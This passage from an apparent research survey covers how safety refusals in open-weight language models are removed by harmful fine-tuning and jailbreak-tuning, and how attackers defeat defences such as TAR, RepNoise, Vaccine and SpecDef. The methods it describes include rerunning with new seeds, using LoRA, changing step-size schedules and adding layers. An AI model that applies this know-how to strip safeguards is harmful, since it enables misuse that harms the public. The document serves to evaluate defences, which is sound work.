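The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. In one, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three points during the process. They then trained earlier versions on text from later ones, and later versions on text from earlier ones. The second approach gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). But text from earlier versions may be easier to predict, which would lower the loss even if the models had no tendency to return to their pretrained state.

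Ji and colleagues tested whether more strongly aligned models revert faster. They trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, and the initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, and when they reversed the order, so the effect isn't specific to safety.

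Even 10,000 examples is little alignment training compared with what a commercial chat model receives. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test elasticity over the whole course of pretraining and alignment because of the cost.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for elasticity in finished chat models. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three selections of 3,000 examples from a harmless instruction dataset. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, those that would change the weights most, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 18.4% for Qwen and from 3.2% to 15.1% for Llama. After training on examples with gradients close to the median, it rose only to 5.8% for Qwen and 4.9% for Llama.

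The high-gradient examples also left the models' outputs closer to those of the base models, as elasticity predicts. But many of these examples required very short answers, while the chat models tended to write long ones, so some of the shift may have been a change of format. Bach and colleagues found only a modest tendency for the gradients in the last layer to point back towards the base model's weights, and no such tendency in the middle layers.

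### TamperBench

Studies of refusals are hard to compare because they use different models, attacks and scoring. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test many models in the same way. They applied nine kinds of modification to 21 open-weight models from the Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, none larger than 8 billion parameters.

Two of the nine fine-tuned the model on harmless text from books, one updating all weights and the other using LoRA. Another two, split the same way, used harmful requests paired with compliant answers. A fifth used the same kind of harmful data in French. Three were forms of *jailbreak-tuning*, in which the training examples also contain a jailbreak prompt. The ninth altered the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

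For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings, varying factors such as the step size and the number of steps (up to 1,024). They kept the result with the highest StrongREJECT score among those within their one-tenth limit on lost MMLU-Pro score. For the ninth attack, which took seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning run, they used one fixed setting.

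The worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the models and averaged 0.84 across all of them. Plain harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, at 0.82 when all weights were trained and 0.81 with LoRA. In smaller trials with larger models, LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised the score to 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.86 for Qwen3-32B.

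After an attack, post-trained Qwen3 models usually scored lower than the corresponding base models, while post-trained Llama-3 models usually scored higher. To find out why, Hossain and colleagues looked at the parts of the StrongREJECT score separately. The table gives averages over the malicious attacks.

| Model | Refusals after attack, base | Refusals after attack, post-trained | Specificity (1 to 5), base | Specificity (1 to 5), post-trained |
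|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9% | 15% | 4.76 | 4.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10% | 10% | 4.78 | 4.82 |
| Llama-3-1B | 20% | 12% | 4.33 | 4.71 |

The post-trained Qwen3-4B refused slightly more often than its base model and gave less specific answers when it complied. Post-training did not change how often Llama-3 8B refused, but the model's answers became slightly better, probably because it followed instructions better. Small models can look resistant because they are worse at following instructions. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, for example, scored lower than Qwen3-8B-Base mainly because its answers were worse.

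If more alignment always led to a stronger rebound, post-trained models should refuse less than base models after an attack. Only the smallest Llama in the table fits that prediction. But this comparison is a rough test, because post-training teaches a model more than safety.

### Defended models under the same attacks

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to keep their refusals. Most did about as well as the ordinary model. One, CRL, averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as the ordinary model, but did better after harmless fine-tuning (0.26 against 0.35).

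TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. After malicious attacks, the TAR-trained model refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the score rose to 24% when another model graded the answers by their content.

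How much TAR helps also depends on the automatic evaluator used. With a second evaluator, TAR averaged 0.41 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, yet attacks still produced average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70.

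Some defences helped against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 steps and data that was 2% harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, Qwen3-8B's score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. But every tuned defence they tested still ended at 0.82 or higher against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning. A developer who tested Booster only against the weaker attack would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

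### Testing as if the refusals were gone

A released model's refusal rate is a poor measure of the risk of publishing it if anyone can remove its refusals. OpenAI therefore removed gpt-oss's refusals in its own tests before releasing the model. For these tests, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

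The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on general benchmarks held up. They then trained the model to do as well as possible at biology, where it could use a web browser, and at hacking-competition puzzles. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats.

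The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this fine-tuning did not bring the model to the High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

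OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what other open models already offered. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The greater uncertainty is what later fine-tuning could achieve, because the test used OpenAI's best training methods of 2025 and someone can fine-tune the same weights years later with better methods and data.

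As assumed, people did strip the refusals. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of open-model variants without refusals, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

Such tests were unusual in 2025. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that Meta or Alibaba had tested their models by trying to remove the safeguards, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests giving auditors full access to a model so they can estimate the worst case after adversarial fine-tuning.

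In October 2026, Moonshot instead removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning while keeping its general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it did not want to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This method does not rely on refusals, but it works only if fine-tuning cannot easily teach the model the missing skills.

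## Safeguards trained against simulated fine-tuning

Ordinary refusal training shapes how a model behaves at release, without accounting for later fine-tuning. Since 2023, researchers have proposed more than a dozen defences that include later fine-tuning in the training objective. Some aim to stop harmful fine-tuning from working, while others let it work but make it ruin the model's general ability.

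### The two loops of TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues used Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) mainly to stop unlearned knowledge from coming back, and also to protect refusals. They begin with a safeguard that need not resist tampering. For hazardous biology, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to turn its internal states on hazardous biology text into random vectors while still predicting ordinary text well. This alone lowered its WMDP-Bio score to 27%, about the level of guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 62% on average.

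TAR then repeats a cycle 750 times:

1. Copy the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. At several points along the way, measure on a separate batch of hazardous text how far the attack is from failing. This measure is the tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$.
3. Compute the direction in which the attacked weights would have to move to lower that loss.
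4. Discard the copy and move the original weights $\theta$ in that direction, while also training them to keep their ordinary abilities. This is the outer loop.

The outer loop therefore minimises

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta),$$

where the expectation is an average over several kinds of simulated attack and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between resistance and ability. Applying a direction found at the attacked weights to the original ones is a shortcut. An exact gradient would have to trace how each change in $\theta$ alters all 64 steps, which is too expensive for a model of this size.

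The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ matters a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried rewarding a high prediction loss on hazardous text after the attack, but the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps and then quickly fell. They switched to rewarding high *entropy*, which means predictions spread evenly over the vocabulary, and the simulated attacks then failed throughout. For refusals, the loss instead rewards the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a compliant answer.

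Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology model with 28 fine-tuning attacks, most lasting 1,000 steps and some lasting 5,000. After the attacks, it averaged 31% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 57% to 60% for four other unlearning methods and 71% for the undefended model. They claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. TAR helped refusals much less. After five attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% without TAR. The biology safeguard also cut accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 67% to 55%.

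In one of their side experiments, the protection depended on which attacks the inner loop included. A two-stage attack raised an early version of the model to a score of 59% on WMDP-Bio. After they added a 64-step version of that attack to the inner loop, the 500-step version reached only 30%. The training therefore carried over to a much longer attack of the same kind, but only after the developers had included that kind in the inner loop. Two attacks with LoRA still broke the final model.

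### Turning harmful text into noise

RepNoise takes another route and simulates no attack. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from the observation that safety training tends to leave harmful abilities in place, and try to strip the relevant information from the model's internal states. Their loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\mathrm{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\mathrm{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\mathrm{ascent}}.$$

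The first term is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text. The second measures how far the internal states at every layer are from random noise on harmful text. The third is the prediction loss on harmful answers, which is subtracted so that training makes those predictions worse.

Most of RepNoise's resistance to harmful fine-tuning seems to come from its noise term. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, at three step sizes, and used a classifier to score the results for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. A model trained without the noise term ended between 0.26 and 0.77, and the RepNoise model between 0.08 and 0.13.

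### Making harmful fine-tuning ruin the model

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can also work by ensuring that a harmful model isn't capable. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) argues that most earlier defences only make harmful fine-tuning harder, because following the gradient on harmful data still makes the model more harmful. Its method, SEAM, tries to make following that gradient reduce the model's capability.

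The trap uses the same effect that can erode a trigger response. A training step on harmful examples makes the model worse at ordinary tasks if the harmful and ordinary gradients point in opposing directions. Suppose both gradients have length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is $-0.5$ and the step size is 0.1. One step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.05. SEAM lowers the cosine by adding it to the training loss. It also trains the model to refuse, and it makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to ordinary performance.

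Minimising the cosine exactly would require second derivatives for every pair of weights. SEAM avoids this by computing each gradient at the current weights and at slightly shifted ones, then using the difference. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker then cannot succeed, since weak attacks leave the model mostly harmless and strong ones leave it useless. But SEAM trained the gradients to oppose each other at the released weights, and both gradients change as an attacker changes those weights, so they may not stay opposed.

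Two related designs achieve the same effect in different ways. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, such as a recipe in reply to a question about weapons. The SDD paper predicts that an attacker who trains away this behavior will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

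### Four templates for fifteen defences

Zloczower and colleagues found that fifteen published defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later, come down to four forms of training objective. The look-ahead template is the most general:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{def}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \mathrm{SimAttack}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_h).$$

The alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles ordinary ones well. $\theta'$ is the weights after a simulated attack that trains on harmful data $\mathcal{D}_h$, and $R$ is a penalty on the attacked model. In TAR, $R$ is high if the attacked model is confident about hazardous text. In Booster, $R$ is high if a single training step on harmful data greatly reduces the loss on that data. OpenMark uses the same idea in its penalty for protecting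 a watermark. In CTRAP, $R$ is high if the model still works after the harmful step. The same formula can therefore be used either to block an attack or to make the attack break the model.

| Template | What the training objective covers | Defences | Tested by Zloczower and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Bounded changes to the weights or internal states | 6 | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
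| Information removal | Internal states on harmful text at release | RepNoise | None |
| Look-ahead | The model after a short simulated attack | 5, including TAR | Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling | A link between harmful learning and lost ability | SEAM, SDD | SDD |

The remaining defence, KT-IPA, combines information removal with look-ahead. Robust-basin defences train the model to keep refusing under the worst disturbance within some limit. Two examples are Vaccine, which disturbs the model's internal states, and VAA, which disturbs its weights and focuses on the training examples where the model is currently weakest.

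The objective in each template covers a limited set of attacks or a limited region around the released weights. Experiments are needed to show whether the protection extends further.

### The same attacks with other seeds and other code

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the published attacks on the released RepNoise and TAR models. For RepNoise, they kept the original code, data and settings but shuffled the training examples, which the original code always fed in the same order. At the two larger step sizes, the most successful of five runs made the RepNoise model about as harmful as the undefended one. When they replaced the custom training code with a widely used Hugging Face program, the attack succeeded more consistently.

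TAR's results were just as sensitive. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks five times each with different random seeds. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45% on WMDP-Bio. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%. Changing how the step size varied over the run made the attack succeed reliably. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, an MIT thesis (Zhang, 2025), found that TAR helped, but that the same attack could succeed from one initialisation and fail from another.

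This variability favours the attacker, who can try again and keep the best result. If each run has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%.

Tamirisa and colleagues later traced part of the discrepancy to their data-loading software, which had ignored the seeds they set. As a result, the test attacks presented the data in orders already used in the model's training, and some of its resistance was specific to those orders. With this fixed, TAR consistently held for 500 steps, but between 500 and 1,000 steps the results varied with the seed.

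Qi and colleagues suspect that when TAR does resist an attack, it relies on unstable training, which an attacker can smooth out. The first steps of a typical attack produced enormous gradients, which probably moved the weights too far and broke the model. The knowledge was still there, since training on data that TAR was meant to leave alone largely restored the WMDP-Bio score. RepNoise models regained much of their tendency to answer harmful questions after training on 100 examples with no harmful content. In the terms used for unlearning, both methods had suppressed their targets rather than removed them.

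TAR had side effects that did not show up in the original tests. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%, and the biology model often gave garbled answers to questions like "What is microbiology?"

The original paper also made TAR look stronger by averaging its results over 28 attacks. The two attacks that used LoRA broke TAR but barely changed the average, even though an attacker would choose one of them.

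### The same attack for three epochs

Qi and colleagues had shown that small changes to an attack could defeat two defences. Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker keeps the same attack but trains for longer. They applied six defences to each of four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then used LoRA to fine-tune every defended model on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers, for three *epochs* (passes through the data), or 3,375 steps. They did this at three step sizes, for a total of 72 runs, plus 12 on undefended models for comparison.

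They measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points in each run. Harmfulness was the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 new requests, and ability was accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions from four standard tests. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases in individual runs ranging from 0.022 to 0.520.

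Every run went up, but this is weaker evidence than the comparison with undefended models, because many of the defended models started close to zero and even a rise of 0.022 counts as an increase. On Llama-3.1-8B at the largest step size, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so after three epochs the defences had made practically no difference. Across all four models, most of the defended runs turned harmful during the first epoch, at about the same point in training as the undefended model.

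The results were not uniform, as these four runs at the largest step size show.

| Model and defence | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Vaccine | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr-7B, CTRAP | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3-8B, VAA | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr-7B, VAA | At most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine failed outright on Llama-2, since the attack made the model both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP on Zephyr is a partial success at best. The model lost about 13% of its capability, which would narrowly disqualify the attack under a 10% limit like the one Hossain and colleagues set in TamperBench, though that limit applies to a different test. But an attacker might well accept that loss for a harmfulness score of 0.521.

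With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell back, while the attack reduced the model's ability to about the level of guessing. VAA was not meant to be a self-destruct defence, so a defence's intended mechanism does not always predict how it behaves under attack.

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear case of resistance. Harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any of the three step sizes. However, the defended model was much less capable even before any attack, with an ability of 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. Harmfulness may be low partly because the model writes poor answers, as with the small models in TamperBench. Zloczower and colleagues also note that the attack lasted only three epochs and that VAA might fail under a longer one.

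The study used one seed per run and one dataset, and it did not include TAR, RepNoise or SEAM. SAM-unlearning was built to remove biology knowledge, and the researchers had to adapt it to refusals. The attacker trained only on harmful examples, with nothing to help the model keep its abilities, so a more careful attacker might have preserved more of them. But only the length varied within a run, so the erosion cannot be attributed to an attack tailored to the defence.

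### How far a simulation reaches

A defence of this kind can hold against attacks longer than those simulated in training. TAR simulated 64 steps and held for about 500. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and each increase made the resistance last longer. But these results come from particular models and attacks, and the training objective covers only the simulated steps. It gives no guarantee even for the first 64, because it minimises an average over the attacks that the developers sampled, while a real attacker looks for the most effective one.

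Longer simulations also take a lot of compute for the resistance they add. TAR trained on 48,000 simulated attack steps (750 cycles of 64) to withstand about 500 real ones.

These defences can still be useful, and their inventors mostly don't claim that they are permanent. Rosati and colleagues call a defence viable if an attacker would need more training steps than their budget allows. Tamirisa and colleagues expect that attackers can eventually get around TAR, and present it as a way to raise attackers' initial costs. Qi and colleagues criticise such methods but accept that they may raise costs in some cases. They point to the ratings for safes, where TL-15 means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers find that rating useful although no one believes the safe is impregnable.

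Open-weight models differ from safes in two ways. A safe that holds for fifteen minutes is useful because a guard may arrive in that time, but nobody interrupts a person who is fine-tuning a model at home. One person who removes a model's safeguards can also upload the result for everyone, whereas opening one safe doesn't open the others of the same type. Thousands of refusal-free variants are already on Hugging Face, so this would probably happen. A defence that makes an attack take ten times as much work may stop an amateur who has to do it alone, but not one who can download somebody else's copy.

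### What would show that costs have gone up

The case for raising costs needs a measurement that few studies provide. Let $C(a;\theta)$ be the full cost of an attack $a$ that brings the model $\theta$ to a given level of harmfulness without making it useless. The cost includes failed attempts, the search for good settings and the attacker's working time. The benefit of a defence is then the ratio

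$$\rho = \frac{\min_a C(a;\theta_{\mathrm{def}})}{\min_a C(a;\theta_0)},$$

where $\theta_{\mathrm{def}}$ is the defended model and $\theta_0$ the same model without the defence. If an attack on the undefended model costs \$20, a ratio of 100 would bring it to \$2,000. This would deter some people, though hardly a criminal group or a state. A forum post, *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, calls for research on how improvements in tamper resistance relate to attack costs.

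Existing results give little reason to expect a large ratio. At the larger step sizes, five runs of an attack were enough to defeat RepNoise, which takes five times the compute of a single run. The curves in *A Few Steps Further* mostly show defended and undefended models turning harmful over the same stretch of training. However, they don't show the minimum compute an attack needs, because each run followed a schedule of step sizes planned for all three epochs, and an attacker trying to save compute would choose a shorter one.

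*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) scores defences in a way that rewards delay. Every 100 steps of a 500-step attack, it multiplies the model's error rate on WMDP-Bio by its accuracy on general tests, and the final score is the area under the resulting curve. A model that resists the attack for 400 steps therefore scores higher than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. Of eleven models, the TAR version of Llama-3-8B scored lowest, at 0.145, because its general ability collapsed. The best of the three defended models scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.316, a difference too small to be meaningful with 100 questions per test.

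A convincing demonstration would have several teams attack the same released model, each free to tune its methods, and would report the cheapest successful attack. It would also have to include attacks other than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can often get what they want by manipulating its prompts or internal states, at much lower cost and without changing any weights. If such an attack costs \$5, or a comparable open model without the defence is available, raising the price of fine-tuning to \$2,000 adds no protection. A developer can also slow fine-tuning directly, without simulating any attack, by rewriting the weights so that each training step achieves less.

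These safeguards have better prospects when users aren't trying to remove them. Such users don't search for the strongest attack or rerun a failed one, so good average results have some value. Qi and colleagues suggest that preventing accidental removal is a realistic goal for these defences. Showing that a defence meets this goal would require tests on common fine-tuning datasets, with several seeds and a check that the defended model still learns the new task. In one small test of this sort, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR biology model on economics texts. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 60% to 65%, while its WMDP-Bio score rose only from 28% to 30%.

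## Rewriting the weights so that fine-tuning is slow

TAR and similar defences train a model against simulated attacks. A developer can instead rewrite the model's weights without changing its outputs, so that later training makes slow progress or breaks the model. This is possible because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs.

A simple model with two weights outputs $w_2w_1x$ for an input $x$. Multiplying $w_1$ by 10 and dividing $w_2$ by 10 leaves the output the same for every input. This is called a *function-preserving reparameterization*. Another example is the rewriting of attention matrices that the SELF fingerprint has to withstand.

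The gradients do change, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. After the rewriting, the gradient for $w_1$ is a tenth of its former size and the gradient for $w_2$ is ten times its former size. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $w_2w_1$, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the product by about

$$-\eta g\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

The rewriting raises the bracket from 2 to about 100, so the same step size moves the output about fifty times as far. Rosati and colleagues state the general rule in their paper on information removal. In plain gradient descent, multiplying one weight by $\alpha$ and dividing another by $\alpha$ to compensate has the same effect as leaving both weights alone, dividing the first one's step size by $\alpha^2$ and multiplying the second one's by $\alpha^2$.

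Moving further with each step can make training faster. It hinders training only when the steps become so long that they overshoot.

### Why curvature limits the speed of training

Whether a step overshoots depends on the *curvature* of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(u,v) = \tfrac12\,(h_1u^2 + h_2v^2),$$

with its minimum at zero. Each step of gradient descent multiplies $u$ by $1-\eta h_1$ and $v$ by $1-\eta h_2$. If $\eta$ is larger than $2/h_1$, $u$ grows at every step and training diverges. A safe choice is $\eta = 1/h_1$.

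With curvatures $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0.1$, the safe step size is 1, and each step multiplies the error in the flat direction $v$ by 0.9. Halving that error takes about 7 steps. Raising $h_1$ to 100 reduces the safe step size to 0.01, so each step multiplies the error by 0.999, and halving it takes about 693 steps. The loss along $v$ is unchanged, and progress is slower only because both directions share a step size.

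In a language model, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, called the *Hessian*, describes the curvature, and its largest singular value corresponds to $h_1$. Standard results for smooth losses show that the worst-case number of gradient descent steps grows with the largest curvature. Even with Nesterov's accelerated method, the fastest possible gradient-only method for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, the number of steps grows with the square root of the largest curvature, so a hundredfold increase in curvature would mean about ten times as many steps.

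However, these results show how many training steps are enough, not that fewer would fail. In the quadratic example, a single step of size $1/h_1$ removes the error in the steep direction, however large $h_1$ is. High curvature therefore hinders an attacker only if the harmful behaviour requires movement in flatter directions. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of defences that rely on the *condition number*, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest (10 in the first example and 1,000 in the second). The paper calls a high condition number necessary but not sufficient for slow training.

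### SpecDef

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show how to raise the curvature by changing the weights directly. They prove that the Hessian's largest singular value is at least the product of a weight matrix's largest singular value and several other factors, which depend on the rest of the network and on how well the main directions of the matrices line up. If none of these other factors is zero, a developer can raise the curvature above any chosen level by increasing the weight matrix's largest singular value.

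Their method, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), does this without changing the outputs. Any weight matrix can be written as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest few singular values by a factor $\alpha$, which turns $\Sigma$ into $\tilde\Sigma$, and adds a layer that compensates:

$$\big(U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top\big)\big(U\tilde\Sigma V^\top\big) = U\Sigma V^\top = W.$$

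With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, a singular value of 3 becomes 30,000, and the added layer divides by 10,000 in the same direction. The developer does this once, before release. Rewriting ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

To choose $\alpha$, the developer first finds the smallest step size at which training still has an effect. Many language models learn nothing at step sizes below $10^{-6}$, so a multiplier of about a million is a reasonable starting point. An attacker's steps are then either too small to change the model's behaviour or large enough to break it.

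Rosati and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by inflating the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful data with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They ended a run when the model's harmfulness score passed 0.6 or its perplexity doubled, and counted the doubling as collapse. The table gives averages over three runs.

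| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Step size $10^{-6}$ | Step size $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 293 steps, score 0.62 | 40 steps, score 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 33 steps, score 0.67, some runs collapsed | 10 steps, score 0.25, some runs collapsed |
| 10,000 | 13 steps, score 0.62, some runs collapsed | 10 steps, score 0.16, all runs collapsed |
| 1,000,000 | 10 steps, score 0.04, all runs collapsed | 10 steps, score 0.03, all runs collapsed |

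The model rarely learned slowly in these tests. At the highest multiplier, it broke within ten steps at all five step sizes Rosati and colleagues tried, much as a self-destructing model is meant to. At the smallest step size, moderate multipliers made the attack faster, as in the two-weight example, where a larger gradient moves the output further. Rosati and colleagues say that small multipliers are not meant to protect a model. A developer who chose a multiplier of 1,000 to be cautious could therefore make the model easier to attack.

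The threshold depends on the model and the attack. On gpt-oss-20b with LoRA, an attack on the undefended model took between 193 and 580 steps. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run collapsed, but with 1,000, some still reached the target. Optimisers that use curvature did not get around the defence at high multipliers. The best of them, Muon, reached the target in 140 steps instead of 316 at a multiplier of 1,000, but every run collapsed at 100,000. None of the earlier defences in the same paper's relearning test held at every step size.

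SpecDef also worked on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, from which other researchers had erased the ability to produce nudity. After LoRA training to restore that ability, the unprotected model produced about 311 instances of nudity on a set of 205 prompts, a model protected by an earlier defence called IMMA produced 128, and the SpecDef model produced none.

Scores on four standard language benchmarks changed by at most one point, even with a multiplier of a billion. But when Rosati and colleagues tried quantization and simple rescaling as attacks, both immediately made the SpecDef model numerically unstable. This is also a drawback for ordinary users, because many quantize open models.

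### The limit theorem

The same paper proves that a well-informed attacker can undo this kind of defence, which Rosati and colleagues call *spectral reparameterization*. Such defences, including SpecDef, raise the largest singular value of a model's Hessian to at least a chosen level $c$ while keeping the model's outputs within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original.

They first show that any method that can raise $c$ without limit must do so through the weight matrices. The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the other parts of the network, such as the activation functions, do not greatly amplify signals or their derivatives. It covers feed-forward networks and extends to common architectures under further technical conditions.

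The second theorem gives the cost of reversing the change. Let the network have $n$ weight matrices $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$, and let $M$ be the largest singular value among them. For any whole number $k$, an attacker can achieve

$$\max_i \sigma_1(\theta_i) \le M^{1/k}$$

by adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers, where $\sigma_1$ is a matrix's largest singular value. The attacker does this with a second function-preserving rewriting. The model's size grows in proportion to $k$, and this is the sense in which fast training comes back at a linear cost.

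This favours the attacker. If $M$ is a million, $k = 3$ reduces it to 100. The developer can increase $M$ to a trillion with almost no effort, but $k = 6$ then reduces it to 100. The attacker's effort grows only with the logarithm of $M$.

Experiments support this. After Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, adding one layer restored training at a multiplier of 100,000, two layers at a million and three at a billion. Restoring training took more parameters when they applied SpecDef to every layer of SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small chat model, which more than doubled its size to 876 million parameters. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required about four times as many parameters again, and a multiplier of ten million about ten times as many. In the second case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Many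 gaming computers have that much graphics memory. The defence less than tripled the time per step for an attacker who knows the method, so it contributes little to the cost ratio $\rho$ defined for simulated-attack defences. Undoing the defence on a much larger model would require expensive hardware, but so would fine-tuning that model without the defence.

Rosati and colleagues draw a broader conclusion than the two theorems prove. They write that any method that maximises the time needed to learn harmful behaviour is vulnerable to this attack. Besides raising curvature, a developer could in principle trap the model in a region that gradient descent cannot escape. They reject this option because such traps are rare in deep networks, hard to find and possible to escape by adding noise to the training. A developer could also in principle place the weights far from any harmful solution. They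 reject this too, because pretrained weights already lie close to the solutions of most tasks and past attempts to increase the distance have failed. These are good reasons to expect little from either option, but they rest on earlier studies and do not prove that either is impossible.

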